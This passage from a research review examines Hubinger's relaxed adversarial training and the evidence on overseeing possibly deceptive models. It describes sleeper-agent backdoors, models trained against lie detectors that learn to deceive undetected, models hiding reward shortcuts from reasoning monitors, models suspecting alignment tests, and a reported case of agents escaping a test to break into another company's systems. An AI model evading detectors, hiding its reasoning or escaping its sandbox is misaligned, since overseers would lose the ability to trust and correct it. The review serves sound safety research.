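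In debate, one debater has to defend an answer it doesn't believe, so the check must allow this while ruling out deceptive alignment. The debaters also need to learn what deception looks like inside a model. The obvious way to teach them is with examples, which requires producing deceptive models. The proposal that trains a separate agent alongside M discards the agent at the end, but a deceptive agent could still do harm during training by choosing its actions to influence what M learns or by breaking out of its sandbox.

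Microscope AI avoids many of these problems if people can distinguish a model that predicts from one that optimizes. That distinction may fail, because asking a model for the best action in some situation requires it to search for one, at least implicitly. A commenter on the 2019 post gave the example of predicting Apple's share price on the day it reveals a new phone. The model might need to determine whether Apple's engineers had overcome some technical obstacle, and it might do so by searching for a solution itself. STEM AI has a related gap, since a model that reasons only about mathematics and engineering could still build another model that reasons about people.

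### Four conditions on the overseer

Hubinger proposed using an older, trusted copy of M as the judge to solve the recursion problem, in which a faulty M makes the overseer faulty too. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* includes a schedule for these inspections. Let r be the smallest number of training steps after which a model could deceive an overseer that uses the earlier copy. Developers inspect the model after r − 1 steps, just before it could do so. If r is 1,000 and the overseer finds a fault, it can locate where the fault began by repeatedly halving the interval, which takes about ten inspections.

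This is efficient, but Hubinger gives no way to measure r, and the scheme fails if r is set too high. He also thought humans would probably need to help with oversight, at least early on, to keep Amp(M) more aligned and more capable than M.

Even a trustworthy overseer has to be good enough at its job. Let ε be the largest risk of unacceptable behavior in deployment that developers will tolerate. Hubinger sets four conditions:

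1. If the overseer puts the risk below ε, the risk really is below ε.
2. If the risk is above ε, some description of a situation would convince the overseer of this.
3. The adversary can find such a description without too much difficulty.
4. Training can find, without too much difficulty, a model that the overseer is confident has a risk below ε.

The first condition requires good estimates of which situations will come up in deployment. Hubinger notes that if helping the overseer requires M to learn more about how deployment differs from training, a deceptive M could use that knowledge to choose when to misbehave.

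The second and third are easier than they look, because the overseer is uncertain by default. Christiano thought building a good adversary was the most fundamental obstacle. In Hubinger's version, much of that difficulty lies instead in the overseer's probability estimates.

Hubinger considers the fourth condition the most critical, because here the overseer's uncertainty can keep the scheme from working. Suppose an overseer that knows nothing about a model gives it a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that ε is 0.01%. For simplicity, suppose also that a dangerous model is certain to fail in deployment and a safe one never does. If the overseer can't see inside the models, its estimate stays at 10% for all of them, so it continues to penalize safe models along with the dangerous ones it should penalize. To lower the estimate for a safe model to 0.01%, developers need an inspection that safe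 models always pass and that only about one dangerous model in 1,100 passes.

Developers therefore need to find a safe model and be able to show that it is safe, and the model has to remain competitive with models that nobody can inspect. A safe model would presumably make itself as transparent as it could, but a large network might still be too hard to read.

### What the tools would have to reveal

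Christiano proposed a standard for trusting an overseer, called ascription universality. It roughly requires that, whatever we learn about the beliefs of M and Amp(M), we should trust Amp(M)'s predictions over our own. Hubinger thought this was stronger than necessary, since the overseer only has to be reliable on questions that matter for oversight. But those questions are mostly about M's internals, so he concluded that Amp(M) has to know more about M than M does. This may be less demanding than it sounds, because a model need not know much about its own parameters, just as people know little about their own neurons.

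He lists four things that the tools might need to show:

- what M knows about the world, including knowledge that it uses but never states
- which factors most affect its decisions, so that an overseer could notice that M behaves well only under some condition
- what M would do in situations that nobody can construct, such as seeing the factors of RSA-2048
- what M is searching for, if it searches over possible plans

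Developers can gain such knowledge by inspecting the trained model, rewarding it during training for being transparent, or choosing an architecture that is easier to understand. Hubinger expected that some combination of all three would be necessary, and that it would have to keep working as models grew.

One of his examples combines them. If the most capable models consist of a world model, a search procedure and an objective, developers could build a separate part for each, inspect the parts to make sure that the world model contains none of the objective, and reward the model for keeping the parts separate. The overseer would then check that the objective is aligned and that the other parts don't favor any particular values. A second example keeps only the world model, which people would consult as in microscope AI.

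Shah doubted that real models divide into a world model, search and objective. He guessed that there are many ways to be intelligent that don't fit these concepts, and he was more comfortable with the division as an aid to thinking than as a plan. He had drafted this opinion for his newsletter, but after someone pointed out that the division was a minor part of the post, he removed it because he couldn't clearly say what bothered him. The doubt still seems reasonable, because ordinary training rewards what works and doesn't favor parts that correspond to human concepts. But the doubt counts only against these two examples, since an overseer could in principle look for the four kinds of information in a model with some other structure.

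Hubinger acknowledged that the proposal depends heavily on transparency tools. He thought it should mostly work if a safe model can make itself transparent with reasonable effort, but gave it "little chance of working" if no method for this exists. He defended the work as a way to learn what transparency research should aim for, and ideally to identify the easiest kind of transparency that would be enough.

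This is a fair defense of the 2019 post as a research program, but a weaker one of the eleven proposals as plans. A plan needs some reason to expect that its missing component is possible, and describing the component precisely doesn't provide one. The 2020 comparison can still show which training methods would make the component easier to build.

### The tools in order of difficulty

Three years after the original post, Hubinger (2022) set out eight levels of transparency in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, roughly in the order he expected researchers to reach them. He had come to see transparency as the hardest to replace of the conditions necessary for success, and the least likely to be met by default.

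The levels differ in what the tools cover and what people can do with them:

| What the tools cover | Inspect a trained model | Understand how training shaped it | Train on what the tools report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some parts of a model | level 1 | level 2 | level 3 |
| The whole model, if it is not deceptive | level 4 | level 5 | level 6 |
| The whole model, even if it is deceptive | no separate level | level 7 | level 8 |

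Hubinger calls understanding some parts of a model best-case transparency, because researchers can choose the parts that are easiest to explain. Safety requires worst-case transparency, which can establish that something is absent everywhere in the model. Even if researchers understand many components well, deception could still be in a component they haven't examined or in how the components interact.

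Relaxed adversarial training depends on the property in the last column. Suppose a tool shows that a model cares about gold coins, and developers add a loss term that penalizes this finding. If the tool is robust to training, the model stops caring about gold coins. Otherwise, the model may keep caring about them in a form the tool misses.

With Level 6 tools, Hubinger would start to believe that solving alignment was within reach, and he names relaxed adversarial training as an example of their use. These tools could fail on a deceptive model, but developers could use them from early in training to enforce a property such as myopia, so that no deceptive model ever arises. Levels 4 and 5 don't offer this way to prevent deception. Tools at those levels work only on models that aren't deceptive, and developers can't use them to tell whether a particular model is deceptive.

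Hubinger's case for level 6 also assumes that transparency tools can withstand gradient descent more easily than a deceptive model. Gradient descent takes small local steps that researchers might learn to follow. A deceptive model can plan, so it could decide to behave well, and not think about deception at all, until something very strange happens. Hubinger compares this to a person who learns to beat a lie detector by reasoning about how it works. His view that gradient descent is easier to withstand is a guess, and he also gives the opposing argument that gradient descent can change the model's internals directly and usually has much more computing power behind it than the model has when it runs.

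In 2022 researchers were mostly working on level 1 and had recently made some progress on level 2. Hubinger called progress on level 3, which he thought level 6 would require, "essentially nonexistent". So the method he had proposed in 2019 needed a kind of tool that did not yet exist even in its simplest form. One commenter added that the tree leaves out how fast models change. Researchers might reach level 6 quickly for small networks that classify handwritten digits, but learn little from it about large language models.

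For level 3, Hubinger suggested starting with small experiments that deliberately train against a transparency measure. For instance, researchers had a score that indicates whether a component of a language model copies earlier text. They could train a small model until every such component scored as a copier, then check whether the components only copied or also did other work that the score didn't detect.

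## Evidence from experiments and frontier models

No one seems to have published an attempt to build the whole scheme Hubinger described in 2019, but researchers have tested parts of it. They have tried training a model on the output of a tool that reads its internals, the step on which Hubinger saw almost no progress in 2022.

### Attacking the activations

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, trained a classifier to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt, using examples that people had written to fool it (*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, 2022). After the training, people using a software tool could still find new failures, but they needed 26 minutes to find each one instead of 13.

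Hubinger and a team at Anthropic then tested a harder case in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt, then applied adversarial training. This could teach the models to recognize the real trigger more precisely, which made the misbehavior harder to find instead of removing it.

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes on long lists of numbers called activations. In latent adversarial training, the adversary changes these activations directly instead of having to find text that produces bad behavior.

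The current line of work began with two papers from 2024. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper et al.) found that latent adversarial training usually protected models against new kinds of attack better than ordinary adversarial training did. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri et al.) reports using the method to remove planted misbehavior without knowing its trigger.

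*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline for comparison, gives the objective in a compact form. Let f(x) be the activations for a prompt x, and let g be the rest of the model, which turns them into an answer. Each prompt comes with a harmless answer y and a harmful answer ỹ. The loss 𝓛 is high when the model is unlikely to give the answer in question. Training then solves

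$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\| < \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}(g(f(x)+\delta),\, y) - \mathcal{L}(g(f(x)+\delta),\, \tilde{y})$$

The adversary picks a change δ to the model's activations that makes the harmless answer unlikely and the harmful one likely. Training then adjusts the parameters θ to reverse this effect. The size of the change is limited to ε because an adversary that could change the activations freely could make any model fail. This limit serves roughly the same purpose as the rules against unfair descriptions in Christiano's version.

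This relaxes the adversary's task in a different way from Christiano's proposal. A model that misbehaves only when given the factors of RSA-2048 must enter some internal state when it detects them. If a small change to the activations can produce that state, the adversary can trigger the misbehavior without the factors.

But developers supply examples of good and bad answers, rather than having an amplified overseer judge what the model would do and how likely the situation is. They therefore need to know what kind of harm they are looking for. The adversary also doesn't describe the situation in words, and nobody checks whether a given change corresponds to an input that could exist. The search can also miss a trigger spread across many steps of the model's computation, much as an obfuscated rule could defeat an adversary that edits the model.

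Work in 2026 has tried to make the method less dependent on specific examples. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) criticizes earlier versions for steering each attack toward a single harmful behavior, and proposes an adversary that looks for several at once. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) replaces the harmful examples with 66 statements about personality traits. Earlier versions used at least 150,000 benign examples and 500 harmful ones. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) uses a similar design, in which the adversary pushes the model to agree with statements that express undesirable traits.

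Preventing a harm that training never mentioned is better evidence of general robustness than preventing the harms in the training data. But most of this research concerns users who try to get a model to answer harmful requests, so it provides much less evidence about a model with a hidden goal of its own.

### Training on a lie detector's verdict

Experiments at the research organization FAR.AI are more relevant to the main objection to Hubinger's scheme, that a model may learn to pass the overseer's check without becoming safe. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a lie detector to choose which of a model's answers to review carefully.

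The detector is a simple classifier that reads a language model's activations. Researchers train it on answers they know to be truthful or deceptive, then run it on new answers. A careful evaluator scores the answers the detector flags, and a cheap evaluator who is easily fooled scores the rest. These scores determine which answer in each pair counts as better, and the model learns from those preferences.

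The experimenters simulate both evaluators. A lie that passes the detector scores 2, a truthful answer scores 1, and a flagged lie scores −1. The chance that a lie beats the truthful answer is then

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1} \approx 73\% \text{ if it passes}, \qquad \frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1}+e^1} \approx 12\% \text{ if the detector flags it}$$

Training tends to reward any lie the detector misses. In the 2025 study, some models ended up giving deceptive answers more than 85% of the time while evading the detector. Models became mostly honest if the detector caught a large enough share of lies, or if training kept them close enough to their original behavior.

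Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the experiment on larger models. They set the detector to catch 99% of lies and limited how far training could move each model from its starting point. The share of answers that were deceptive and passed the detector fell from 34% for a 1-billion-parameter model to 14% for a 405-billion-parameter model. Rejecting every flagged answer without using the careful evaluator worked about as well.

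False alarms were the main problem. At a setting that caught 90% of lies, a detector trained on examples from the same source as the task wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of truthful answers for all but the smallest models. At the same setting, a detector trained on a different dataset wrongly flagged more than 30% for one family of models. An overseer in relaxed adversarial training would face this problem constantly, because it has to judge situations unlike any its developers have examples of.

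The improvement with size is encouraging, but the tests were easier than Hubinger's problem in several ways. The lies contradicted information in the prompt, so a careful reader could have caught them, and the models did not write out long reasoning. The detector also read the activations of the original model, which training left unchanged, whereas Hubinger's overseer has to inspect the model being trained, whose internals gradient descent can alter. Hollinsworth and colleagues later retrained the detector on the final models' activations and found similar rates of deception, but they had not trained the models against the retrained detector.

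Some experiments have made a detector's score part of the training signal, as in Hubinger's loss term. Gupta and Jenner (2025) found that models can learn to keep a behavior while the score for that behavior falls. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) saw a similar problem when they used a deception detector to penalize models, but they could prevent it by weighting the penalty suitably or keeping the model close enough to its original behavior.

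This partly supports Hubinger's reply that learning to fool the overseer is ordinary overfitting until a model becomes deceptive, and that developers can solve it. The conditions for honesty were ordinary, such as an accurate detector and limited change to the model. But a model that is still becoming much more capable has to change a great deal, so limiting change may be hard. And a model that still deceives undetected in 14% of its answers falls far short of the worst-case guarantee that the scheme is supposed to provide.

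### Myopic training without a myopia check

Google DeepMind's *MONA* (2025), short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", tests a way to keep training from rewarding long-term schemes. A model might write tests for a program, then write the program, and earn a reward if the program passes. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step for success in the second, so the model can learn to write tests that are too easy.

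MONA cuts that connection. It rewards each action only for its immediate result, rᴵ, plus an overseer's approval, rᴬ, which reflects how useful the action seems for the rest of the task:

$$\text{reward for an action} = r^I + r^A$$

A model trained with MONA may still learn to make plans with delayed benefits, because the overseer can approve of them. But it gains nothing from a strategy whose purpose the overseer doesn't understand, even if that strategy would have worked. In experiments with two-step language tasks and a simple grid world, MONA prevented multi-step cheating that ordinary reinforcement learning produced, without the overseer having to recognize the cheating.

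The method can still reward cheating within a single step, which *MONA* describes as easier to address. It also gives up useful strategies whose value the overseer doesn't recognize. For Hubinger's purposes, the larger gap is that MONA controls what training rewards but doesn't verify how the model reasons. A model that already had a long-term goal, for example from pretraining, could pursue it under a myopic reward. MONA removes one source of long-term goals, but an overseer would still need a separate way to check for them.

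### A penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an overseer can read it without special tools. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) report that Google accidentally trained on this reasoning. A penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to earn reward without doing the task as intended, was also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

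The run was small and not part of any production model, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run. If the shortcuts themselves rose as much, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

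An overseer that read only the written reasoning would have concluded that training was working. Ordinary training pressure is enough to explain this without a deceptive plan. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalize what models write in their reasoning. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) likewise treats monitoring without encouraging evasion as a design problem. Both developers are wary of making the oversight signal part of the loss, which relaxed adversarial training requires.

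However, a model's written reasoning can differ from its internal computation and leave out things that affect its answer. The Google result is therefore weaker evidence about tools that read activations. The lie-detector experiments are a closer test of those tools.

Written reasoning may also be getting less informative without any such penalty. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report for the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested managed problems of about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. A model that can reason this much without writing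 could also work out a plan that never appears in its text.

### Models that suspect a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports another test, in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This weakens the estimate Hubinger derived from a clean training record, which only works if a model can't distinguish training from deployment.

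To show that the model can tell tests from real use, the 96% rate must be compared with how often the model suspects a test in real use. If the two rates were equal, the suspicion would not help the model distinguish the settings, and it might behave the same way in both. It also matters whether the suspicion changes what the model does.

Anthropic has used transparency tools to study the second question. An investigator used them to review transcripts of the company's automated behavioral audits, and another model scored the evidence. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, the internal evidence connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction.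 This omission is serious because a model that behaves better when it suspects a test would make an audit look too favorable.

### What transparency tools can do now

Transparency tools have improved a great deal since 2019. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, a team at Anthropic that includes Hubinger, translate activations into ordinary text. One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

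Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Automated investigators were also better at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model when they had the tool. The descriptions may not be faithful because training rewards reconstruction rather than truth, so the team checked its findings with other methods.

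Simpler tools are already in routine use. OpenAI's internal monitoring first runs classifiers that read activations, then sends suspicious cases to more expensive reviewers. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), by Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, describes similar classifiers that detect when a model is exploiting its reward. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved way to read the concepts a model represents partway through its computation, including intermediate results in its reasoning.

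These tools can sometimes show what information a model has but doesn't output, and which considerations affected a decision. Those were two of the four things Hubinger wanted an overseer to see. But the tools read a model's activations on inputs that someone has run, so they don't establish what the model would do on an input nobody can construct.

They also do not show that a dangerous goal is absent everywhere in the model, as the worst-case transparency in Hubinger's 2022 list would. Two leading teams have moved away from the kind of research that aimed most directly at this. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, from fully understanding a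 model's mechanisms to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include urgency, since written reasoning is becoming less reliable and developers need to investigate misbehavior that has already happened.

One such investigation shows how far practice lags behind the research. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, an independent AI evaluator, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. They relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and could not query the main model involved. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, found that METR's 91-page report never uses the words "activation" or "interpretability".

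Developers' overall safety arguments therefore combine many kinds of evidence. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely in its models, based on experience with earlier models, its training process and its alignment tests. The limitations it lists include that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that their capabilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale. Such a change could violate Hubinger's buffer condition.

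Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review was relatively light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to safeguards or alignment training, so this reassurance will weaken as the models become more capable.
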